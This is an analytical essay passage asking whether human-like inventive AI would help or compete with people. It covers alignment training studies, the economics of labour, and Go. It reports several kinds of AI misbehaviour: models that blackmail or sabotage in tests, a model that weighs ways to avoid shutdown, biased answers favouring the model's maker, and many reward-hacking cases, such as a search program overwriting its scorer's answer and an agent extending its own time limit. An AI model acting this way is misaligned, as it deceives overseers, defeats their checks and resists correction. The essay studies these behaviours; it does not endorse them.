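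In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model misbehaved because Anthropic's safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversation, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story, and had probably picked up from science fiction how an AI behaves in one. The human pattern it followed was therefore people's idea of how machines behave. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

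The team then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
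| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row's result is surprisingly bad, given that every example showed an AI doing the right thing in nearly the same situation. Giving reasons helped far more. The last row is the most encouraging, because the advice came from ordinary chats in which the user had the dilemma and the AI had nothing to gain. Training on this advice still changed what the model did when the model itself was tempted, and took about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

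The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs behaving well, some of it written to show good "mental health", such as handling self-criticism calmly. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In other runs, the benefits of the documents survived later training by trial and error. These results support a weaker version of Kurzweil's second premise, in which machines can learn good aims from human writing if somebody chooses the writing carefully.

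Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions their instructions forbade. Lindsey's team studies what goes on inside models, which is becoming more important because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

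The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training fails to carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on imitations of the temptation tests, almost stopped blackmailing people. In very different situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues also did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. So good character can carry over, but developers cannot yet reliably predict when it will.

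Some models seem to take on a different character when they are being tested. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, the sort in which cheating is rewarded. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting model cheated readily on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It agreed to help only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. This result is more reassuring for ordinary users than for anyone who plans to have machines invent by search, since a search consists of graded tasks.

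Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback, is more pessimistic about this kind of training. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly lie and cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes only teach them to cheat more cleverly. If Christiano is right, the desire for high scores competes with the human-like aims from pretraining, and it gets stronger as developers do more of this training.

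Testing can't fully settle the matter, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models are getting better at recognising artificial tests. In a recent OpenAI study, the models that most often tried to work out what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested. The tests still helped to rank models, but OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation may not be good enough for the next. A superintelligence would be many steps beyond any model tested so far.

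### Human aims can be harmful

Even a perfect copy of human aims would leave the third premise in doubt, since people do a great deal of harm. The chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, which led to the fertilisers that now help feed billions of people. During the First World War he directed Germany's use of chlorine gas as a weapon. His motives seem to have included patriotism and ambition, which are common human aims. A machine patterned on Haber might well develop both fertilisers and chemical weapons.

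Milder human failings matter too. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, reports that when researchers asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. In a person, we would call this loyalty to an employer. A machine inventor with the same bias might overrate its maker's drug without patients knowing.

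The second premise is also in tension with the third. The more closely a machine resembles a person, the less reason there is to expect it to spend its life inventing things for others. Human inventors want credit, money, rest and the freedom to choose their own problems, and most would object to being switched off. If such machines would be people, as the physicist David Deutsch believes, they would have good reason to want these things too. A machine that served people faithfully would have to differ from them in this respect.

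The argument's defenders can reply that most people are decent most of the time, and that a decent machine would be far better than one that cared only about a score. That is a fair point, and probably the best reason to keep training models on human writing. But people behave decently partly because nobody is a thousand times faster than everyone else, so their good behavior among equals doesn't show how they would behave if they had none.

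### A machine with no purpose of its own

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different approach in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). He illustrated the problem with a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. The Claude model that blackmailed Kyle for the sake of American interests reasoned in much the same way.

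Russell suggested three principles instead:

- The machine's purpose is to realise human values as fully as it can. It has no purpose of its own and no built-in wish to protect itself.
- It starts out uncertain what those values are, and may never become completely certain.
- It learns about them by observing the choices that people make.

A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for its owner can have a reason to leave its off switch working. Suppose it thinks the plan has an 80% chance of gaining the owner 10 points and a 20% chance of losing the owner 20. If it simply goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it leaves the off switch working and the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, the owner will stop the bad one, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. So by its own estimate, the robot gains 4 points from being easy to switch off. In general,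 if *U* is the plan's unknown value to the owner, leaving the decision to such an owner is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is never less than the larger of 0 and the average of *U*, which is the most the robot can expect if it decides alone.

The same sum shows where the idea is weak. If the robot becomes certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing from the switch. The owner may also make mistakes. If the owner misjudges a plan, good or bad, with probability *e*, the value of deferring is 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*, which is less than 4 once *e* exceeds one-third. A robot that thought its owner was wrong more than a third of the time would expect to do better by ignoring the switch. A superintelligence might think that about all of us, perhaps correctly, so its designers would want it to have another reason to defer.

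Both approaches can use the same human records, but in different ways. A machine patterned on a coffee drinker might want coffee itself, whereas one built on Russell's principles would watch the drinker's mornings and conclude that the person wants coffee. The second machine would be much more useful as a servant. If its job were to invent, it would learn which diseases people most want cured and treat its answer as open to correction.

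Learning values from behaviour is hard, as Russell acknowledged. People are irrational and weak-willed, so a robot that watched someone fail to quit smoking could easily conclude that the person valued cigarettes above health. People also disagree, and some are "just plain evil", in Russell's words, and a machine should neither help nor imitate them. A machine that served only its owner would help even an owner who wanted to poison someone. A machine that weighed everybody's values would sometimes have to refuse its owner, and somebody would have to decide how it should weigh them.

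Today's language models are not built this way, though developers try to train some of the same behaviour into them. After the training on ethical advice, Claude considered several ways to avoid being shut down, but decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it through a proper process. Russell wanted this behaviour, but here it comes from a trained character rather than from uncertainty about what people value, so it depends on that character carrying over to untested situations.

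Russell's machine would also have to wait for people to answer its questions. At a thousand times human speed, a one-minute wait would feel like nearly 17 hours, and at a million times human speed it would feel like almost two years. Its owners would be under constant pressure to let it guess instead of asking.

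## Whether inventive machines would help people or compete with them

A machine built on Russell's principles could do exactly what its owner wanted and still leave other people worse off, because people's interests conflict and new inventions favour some over others. If a drug company's machine invents a better heart drug, for example, patients benefit, but chemists at a rival company may lose their jobs.

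Economists call two things complements if increasing or improving one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can take the other's place. A bulldozer complements the worker who drives it and substitutes for a crew with shovels. An inventive machine could likewise complement the doctor who prescribes its drugs and replace the chemist who would have designed them.

People could compete with machines for paid work, for resources such as land and electricity, and for credit for discoveries and the sense of purpose that comes from being needed. Someone can be affected by one of these kinds of competition without the others. If software spots every new comet first, an amateur astronomer loses the credit but no income. A pensioner's electricity bill may rise because of a nearby data centre even though the two were never competing for a job.

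### Why likeness could make competition worse

Kurzweil found it reassuring that intelligent machines would come out of human civilisation. For jobs, though, the machines' likeness to people may be a drawback. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that the better a machine imitates a worker, the more easily it can replace that worker. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if its answers can't be told apart from a person's. Workers who can be replaced lose bargaining power as well as wages. A company has to listen to an engineer whose knowledge it can't do without, because it can't own what is in the engineer's head, but it can own software. The trap is that even if a government shared out the proceeds, the recipients would have little power to stop it changing its mind.

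Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitating humans is too modest a goal. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job of his day, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

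The thought experiment leaves out Daedalus's own job. A machine that could replace him would produce new goods as well as cheaper pots, so an economy of such machines would not stagnate. It could still have the bargaining problem, since whoever owned the machines would own most of what they invented.

Robin Hanson's economy of copied brains is the extreme case. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he pictures all tasks as a landscape. The most human tasks, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and an ocean covers those that machines do better. As machines get cheaper, the water rises. People whose tasks are taken over by machines lose out, but other workers may gain, because most tasks complement one another. For example, mass-produced cars raised the pay of machinists and car designers but lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. Hanson thinks machines have so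 far raised wages more than lowered them.

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, whereas a copied brain would be about as good as a person at nearly everything. Once copies were cheap enough for one job, they would be nearly cheap enough for most others, so a small further fall in price could make them competitive with people in many of those jobs at once.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls a copied brain an em (short for emulation). He expects that once investors had scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, competition would push nearly all wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. Human-like inventors might object to working all day for that, but investors could choose whom to copy. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that if docile people turned out to be the most productive, the population might consist mainly of trillions of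 copies of a few very docile minds.

Hanson expected ems (emulations of human brains) to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities. That forecast now looks wrong, but his argument about wages depends only on there being cheap machines that can do what people do.

### What a $5 copy does to pay

Suppose an engineering firm sells designs for $400 each, and each takes an engineer ten hours at $40 an hour. Then a copy of a good engineer that works at the same speed and to the same standard becomes available for $5 an hour. The cost of a design falls to $50. If the firm can rent as many copies as it likes, it won't pay a person more than $5 an hour for identical work, however valuable the design is, because it could rent another copy instead.

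Most of the $5 pays for hardware. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of running an em, plus the cost of training it divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. A $1 million training course split among a million copies would cost $1 per copy, while a human engineer has to recover the cost of an education from a single career.

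Suppose that one of the ten hours still needs a person, perhaps to inspect the site where the part will go. The other nine hours cost $45. If the firm can still charge $400, that leaves $355 for one hour of human work, nearly nine times the old wage.

The engineer may not get it, though. Someone who used to finish four designs in a 40-hour week can now finish 40, and so can every competitor. If competition holds pay at $40 an hour, a design costs $85, and customers must buy ten times as many to keep all the engineers busy. If they buy only three times as many, there is work for three engineers in ten. Jet engines let each airline pilot carry far more passengers, but, as Brynjolfsson notes, people flew so much more that the number of pilots grew.

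If the copies later learn to inspect the site too, the $5 cap applies to the whole job. An engineer's pay could therefore peak just before the copies take over the last human step, so rising pay is poor evidence that a job is safe.

The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *M*ᵞ

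Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers, *H*, and machines that can fully replace them, *U*. The competitive wage is *αY*/*L*. While the machines are too expensive to build, *U* is zero and the wage is *αY*/*H*, so it rises with output per person. Once the machines are worth building, investors add more until a human worker earns only as much as an equivalent machine. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

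In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, so wages do too, while output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years as before. But customers might insist on people for some services, such as nursing or live music. If that meant the exponent on human labour fell from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero, output would double every 27 months. Pay would be 0.05*Y*/*H* and, with the human population growing at 1.5% a year, would double about every 28 months.

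For the same output, however, pay would be a fifth of what it was under the old exponent. Even with growth that fast, pay would take more than five years to recover, which is a long time for anyone who has to pay rent. In the model, investors can also build new machines instantly, so a real economy would change more slowly.

The most hopeful part of Hanson's argument is that people can also earn income from capital. If people kept a constant share of all capital, their average income could rise very quickly even as their wages collapsed. But that is an average, and someone who owned no capital would get none of the growth.

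### Land and energy

The common reply that people would always have something to sell rests on comparative advantage, which suggests that people could find work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Even if machines were better than people at everything, they would be *much* better at some things than at others, so more would get done if they left the rest to people. Hanson points out that technology complemented horses when it gave them carriages and replaced them when it produced cars. Horses could still do some work after that, but it often didn't earn enough to pay for their hay.

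In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Epoch AI argues that the long-run problem is that investment cannot expand some resources, chiefly land and energy. In the short run, new technology might keep wages steady or raise them. But if technological progress eventually slows, people will have to share a fixed supply of these resources with a huge number of machine workers, and Epoch AI thinks it highly plausible that human wages will then fall below subsistence.

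Machines could compete with people without being hostile to them. Hanson imagines ems a few millimetres tall, with many billions living in the volume of a skyscraper and paying rents that most humans could not afford. He thinks a war between humans and ems is unlikely if the two are well mixed in the economy, just as short people do not plot to murder the tall. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because ems could outbid humans for land without a war, and short people have never had that advantage over the tall.

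These arguments are theoretical, and they assume that machines can do nearly everything and that governments mostly leave the market alone. A law that reserved land for people, or gave everyone a share of its rent, would change the result.

### Who gets the benefit

A product can be expensive even if it cost little to invent. Suppose a machine designs, at almost no cost, a pill that a million people need and that costs $1 to make. A hundred thousand of them could pay $500, and the rest could pay only $20. A sole seller would make $19 million by charging everyone $20, and $49.9 million by charging $500. It would therefore charge $500, and 900,000 people would go without the pill. If anyone could make the pill, competition would push the price towards $1.

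Patents therefore matter, and in the United States only a human can be the inventor on one. November 2025 guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and bases inventorship on whether a person conceived the complete, working invention. That person owns the rights at first, and often signs them over to an employer. If no person conceived the invention, nobody can patent it. Someone who only asks a machine for a new drug may therefore be unable to patent the drug it produces.

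That would let rivals copy the drug, which is good for patients if the drug reaches the market. It might not, because a company that expects copies has less reason to pay for trials, or may keep the invention secret.

Safety rules also affect who benefits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the model's safeguards pass many biology questions to less capable models, and that life scientists can apply for fuller access. Scientists whose applications fail get less help than those whose applications are approved.

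Brynjolfsson warns that no economic law ensures that everyone will share in the gains from technology, and gives free trade as a precedent. Economists expected trade to make countries richer and proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and reneged on the compensation. Hanson is less worried, because even a small part of the new wealth would let people live comfortably. They can both be right, since there could be more than enough for everyone while most people still had no way to insist on a share.

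Brynjolfsson would remove the incentives that favour replacing people over equipping them, such as those in the American tax code, rather than slow the technology down. In 2021 the top federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. His proposal seems sensible, but taxes have little effect on the choice if a copy of a machine costs $5 an hour and a person costs $40.

### How Go players got better

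Ten years after AlphaGo's move 37, Go is still the best-documented case of an inventive machine helping people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they had a Go program simulate 10,000 ways the game might continue, and compared the human move's chances of winning with those of the program's choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs the following year.

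The researchers also found the move in each game at which its sequence first differed from every earlier game in their records. After AlphaGo, players made this move earlier in the game. These new moves had scored 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality index before AlphaGo, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Players seem to have learned something general about the game, because memorising the machine's moves can't explain all of the improvement. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. It rose too in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.

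A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but a natural experiment helps. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement. It is also a small example of an invention that helped only those who could get it.

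Go is a favourable case because players can check a program's suggestion by playing on, and audiences want to watch people. AlphaGo therefore did not take the professionals' jobs. Its later versions learned without human games, which may be why people could learn so much from them. This fits Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument that more original machines could exist alongside human creators, as abstract painting does alongside figurative painting, whereas imitative machines offer a shortcut to the same results.

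Chess grandmasters have also learned strategic ideas from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. But *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* points out that games remain a rare case of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. A much-discussed MIT paper on AI and materials discovery has been withdrawn, so it can't serve as evidence here.

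### Competition for paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work AI agents can do from start to finish. Its 240 projects, mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers, include architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

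An agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026. Anthropic reports 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

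The rise matters even more than it may seem, because a client has to pay to check work that may be bad. Suppose an AI attempt costs $5, checking it costs $20, and a professional charges $200. If the client always tries the AI first and hires a professional when it fails, the average cost is:

25 + (1 − *p*) × 200 dollars

where *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds. At 2.5% this comes to $220, so the client should go straight to the professional. At 41.3% it is about $142. The switch comes at 12.5%, so on these figures AI was no competition for freelancers in 2025 and a serious competitor a year later.

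The index still leaves out much of what professionals do. Its creators excluded projects that need physical work, contact with other people, or a wait for results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that its tasks are so well defined and self-contained that a high score would not imply the automation of whole professions. For each task, someone has already worked out what the client needs and written it down. In the engineering example, the index would cover the nine hours of work that a copy can do but little of the tenth.

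Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The true number could be higher or lower, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace people with AI without mentioning it.

### Competition for credit and purpose

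Wade (2024), in *Is AI a Threat to Human Creativity?*, argues that people cannot use up creativity, so Bach's did not leave any less for Vivaldi. But paid opportunities to create are limited, and companies will give many of them to machines that are cheap and good enough. Wade expects people to create less as a result, because most need to earn a living.

This argument is more persuasive for music than for invention, because open problems can be used up. Only one person or machine can be the first to solve a problem, whereas a composer can write another concerto however many already exist.

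Volunteers had spent years rebuilding the source code of old video games from the finished programs when AI agents learned to do the work much faster. On 15 October 2026, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). People who wanted the code benefited, but the volunteers lost a shared project, although most of them lost no income. Go clubs have not had this problem, because their members can always play another game.

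Theoretical computer scientists are competing for attention as well. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 showed 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Researchers with a good paper now have to compete with twice as many submissions for the reviewers' time.

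The committee responded by limiting each author to five submissions, publishing them with the authors' names, and requiring a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, so the rules give credit for understanding an idea, wherever it came from. This suits people like those who worked on the AI-assisted minimum-spanning-tree algorithm. It is unclear whether a video can show that an author understands the work and hasn't just rehearsed a script, and the committee calls the rules experimental.

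Franceschelli and Musolesi note that creativity matters to people's identity, sense of meaning and well-being, so a loss of this kind could do psychological harm even if nobody lost any money. That harm is hard to quantify. It would be a poor reason to withhold a cure for a disease, but perhaps a good reason to leave a few puzzles to the people who enjoy them, if they ask.

### Whether everyone ends up with the same ideas

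Help from a machine can make each person more inventive but the group less varied. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment, each with a different approach that has a 10% chance of working. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If an AI system then suggests one approach with a 20% chance and all ten laboratories adopt it, each laboratory's chance doubles, but the chance that patients get a treatment falls to 20%.

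In practice, AI seems to help individuals but narrow the range of what they produce as a group. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with ideas from AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the natural sciences, which they reported in the *Nature* paper *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI published more papers and received more citations, while the range of topics shrank. This may be partly because AI is most useful where data are already plentiful, which draws people towards established subjects.

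Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first moves of 118,348 games between people, going back to 1600. AI brought a moderate increase in the variety of openings and a burst of change that peaked in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Players developed no major new family of openings. A much larger burst came in the early 20th century, when young Japanese professionals tried radical new openings.

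This is consistent with the finding that play became more novel, because Shin and colleagues compared each game with all earlier games, while Beheim measured how much players of the same period differed from one another, mainly in their first two moves. If every professional adopted the same new move tomorrow, play would be both novel and uniform. There are signs that professionals are converging in this way. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, their moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available.

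Uniformity does little harm in Go, where an opponent will soon expose a bad opening. It is more dangerous in medicine, where a shared mistake may take years to show up. In the example of the ten laboratories, the chance of finding a treatment rises to about 69% if only one laboratory takes up the machine's suggestion and the other nine keep their own approaches. But each of the nine would have to turn down a suggestion that would double its own chances, so their funders would probably have to pay for the variety.

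## How a creative search produces solutions nobody wanted

Inventions often don't do what their designers wanted, a possibility that arguments about jobs and prices leave out. Machines are inventive because a search keeps whatever scores well, including solutions that no person would have tried. The same process causes the failures, because some of those solutions are ones nobody would want.

### The coils in the fusion reactor

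A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, away from its walls. The plasma is unstable, and without constant correction it would touch the wall, lose its heat and damage the reactor. Engineers at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years on a control system that estimated the plasma's state from sensor readings, then used a separate hand-tuned controller to adjust each coil.

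DeepMind (2022) worked with the centre on a neural network to turn sensor readings directly into coil commands. The network set 19 commands at a time, 10,000 times a second. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, because real experiments lasted only a second or two and the team could run only a few. Its score rose as the plasma's outline got closer to a set of target points.

The first controller that worked on the real reactor kept the plasma stable for two seconds. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, told the podcast TalkRL that the physicists were in awe, because they had thought it impossible. But the controller had put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor by using coils meant for another purpose, which no engineer would have done. The physicists asked the team not to use the method again, because they feared it would eventually break the machine.

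Dharna and colleagues recount that the team took those coils away from the controller and retrained it, and it found another way to hold the plasma steady. Riedmiller said the discarded method still gave the physicists a new insight into the physics.

It is hard to say whether the first controller was a discovery or a failure. It did what the DeepMind team had specified, which was to bring the plasma as close as possible to the target shape. The physicists wanted that only if the strain stayed below a safe limit, but nobody had written down this condition because no human engineer would have broken it. The NASA bracket that no tool could make also resulted from a condition nobody had written down.

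The reactor case ended well because people who knew the machine were watching, the damage would have taken time, and one extra rule was enough to prevent it. A drug whose side effects take years to appear would offer none of these advantages.

### Telling a discovery from a trick

In March 2014, Mario Krenn set the Melvin program to look for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. It could use two crystals that emit linked pairs of photons. Each pair could be linked in three ways, so Krenn thought 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement was the absolute limit. A week later, the program had found a layout with 10 dimensions.

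The program had arranged the light paths so that the photons could have come from either crystal, and this uncertainty supplied the extra dimension. After days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had never studied. Nobody had connected the technique with entanglement, and the link led physicists to several further discoveries.

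An agent that played the computer game NetHack surprised another research team just as much. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in a dungeon full of monsters. Earlier programs had often failed, but this one succeeded in 40% of its games. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agent never left the first level. It hunted down and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so every monster's appearance kept changing at random. Eventually a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program counted that as success.

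Both results beat what the designers expected, and both times the program had kept what scored well. The scores didn't show that one was good physics and the other was a trick. People learned this by working out how the program had produced each result, which took Krenn several days even though the layout used only familiar parts.

A single system can produce both useful solutions and unwanted ones. FunSearch, which found the record cap set, also found ways to cheat its scorer. Some of its programs returned complex numbers when the scorer was designed for ordinary ones. FunSearch also found where the computer's memory held the correct answer that the scorer used to check its output, and changed that answer to one that was easier to match.

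Older cases show how little intelligence this takes:

- **The boat race.** In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on CoastRunners, a game in which boats race round a course and collect points for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there for good. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.
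- **The robot claw.** A year later, Amodei and others tried using human judgement as the score. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the one in which a robot hand seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.
- **The radio.** In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary algorithm design a circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second. The winning circuit got a nearly perfect score without producing a signal of its own. It was a radio receiver, and it was amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

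The radio is the most worrying of these examples for anyone who wants inventions, because it was a real device that passed its test but would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers.

### Whether newer models escape the problem

Dharna and colleagues conclude that training models on human writing, which might teach them that nobody wants a boat to go in circles, has not solved the problem. They add that it can make the problem worse, because a more capable system finds exploits that a weaker one would miss. For example, the NetHack agent, whose exploration was guided by a language model's judgments of what looked like progress, found the trick with the mould, which earlier programs in the same game had never found.

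The AI Scientist, the system that writes machine-learning papers, had two hours to run each experiment. When one took too long, it tried to change the limit to four hours instead of speeding up its program. In another project, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills that each puzzle needed. The first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied these descriptions into its labels. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

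These stories show that newer models can cheat, but not how often, because Dharna and colleagues picked their 26 cases for being surprising. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured the rate by giving models tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. The share of attempts that used an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

How developers train a model seems to affect how often it cheats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with extra trial-and-error training, and DeepSeek-V3 itself cheated in only 0.6% of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, calls this comparison only suggestive because it covers one family of models. The survey also draws no conclusion from such figures about whether larger models cheat more or less.

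*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports on five models playing text games in which researchers can reliably detect cheating. When the models played many games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, two never cheated. The other three often discovered how to cheat only after several wins and losses, but a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. A short test could therefore miss the behaviour.

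Some newer models avoid cheating on some tests, which is progress and evidence that cheating isn't inevitable. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a perfect record here, is also the model that misbehaved in situations unlike its safety training. All the models in these benchmarks are older than the ones that solved the great mathematical problems of November 2026.

### Why a big search overrates its winner

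A search can mislead its users even if no candidate cheats. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error:

*U* = *V* + *X*

Here *U* is the score, *V* the true value and *X* the error. Let *V* and *X* be independent and follow a normal bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the curve's average, so the highest score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

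Its true value is only about 2.3. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any high score is luck. In general, the expected true value of a candidate with score *u* is:

*u* × σ*ᵥ*² ÷ (σ*ᵥ*² + σ*ₓ*²)

where σ*ᵥ* and σ*ₓ* are the standard deviations of value and error. If errors were three times as spread out as values, the winner would score about 10.2 and be worth about 1.0.

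A flawless scorer would have found a candidate worth 3.2, but 2.3 is still far better than the average of 0. Searching harder also helps, since the winner among a million candidates is worth about 3.4.

Rare, very large errors change this completely. Suppose one candidate in a hundred triggers a bug in the scorer that adds at least 10 points. Of those candidates, one in ten gains at least 100 points, one in a hundred gains at least 1,000, and so on.

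| Candidates | Winner's score, no bug | Winner's true value, no bug | Winner's true value with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

With this scorer, a small search gives better results than a big one. In a search with ten candidates, there is a 90% chance that none triggers the bug. In a search with 1,000, about ten do, and the winner is nearly always the one with the biggest bonus. The size of the bonus has nothing to do with the candidate's true value, so the winner is, on average, no better than a candidate picked at random.

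Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the chance of an error falls only slowly as its size grows, then the expected true value of candidates above a cut-off falls back to the average as the cut-off rises. This also requires true values to have a sufficiently lighter tail than the errors. If huge errors are rare enough, and there is no limit to how good a candidate can be, the expected true value keeps growing.

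Developers often penalise a model in training for straying too far from its original behaviour, but this does not remove the danger. If the errors in its score are heavy-tailed, the model can raise its average score without limit by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally exploiting an enormous error. The penalty stays small because the model's overall behaviour barely changes.

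Kwa and colleagues also examined two open-source reward models, which are programs that learn to score text as people would. The scores looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those two models. This is weaker evidence about a scorer that runs a candidate's code, because a program that changes the answer it is checked against can get full marks however bad it is.

As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption that error and value are independent probably also fails in practice, which could make outcomes worse than those in the table. For example, the boat raised its score by circling the lagoon, which prevented it from finishing the race as its designers wanted.

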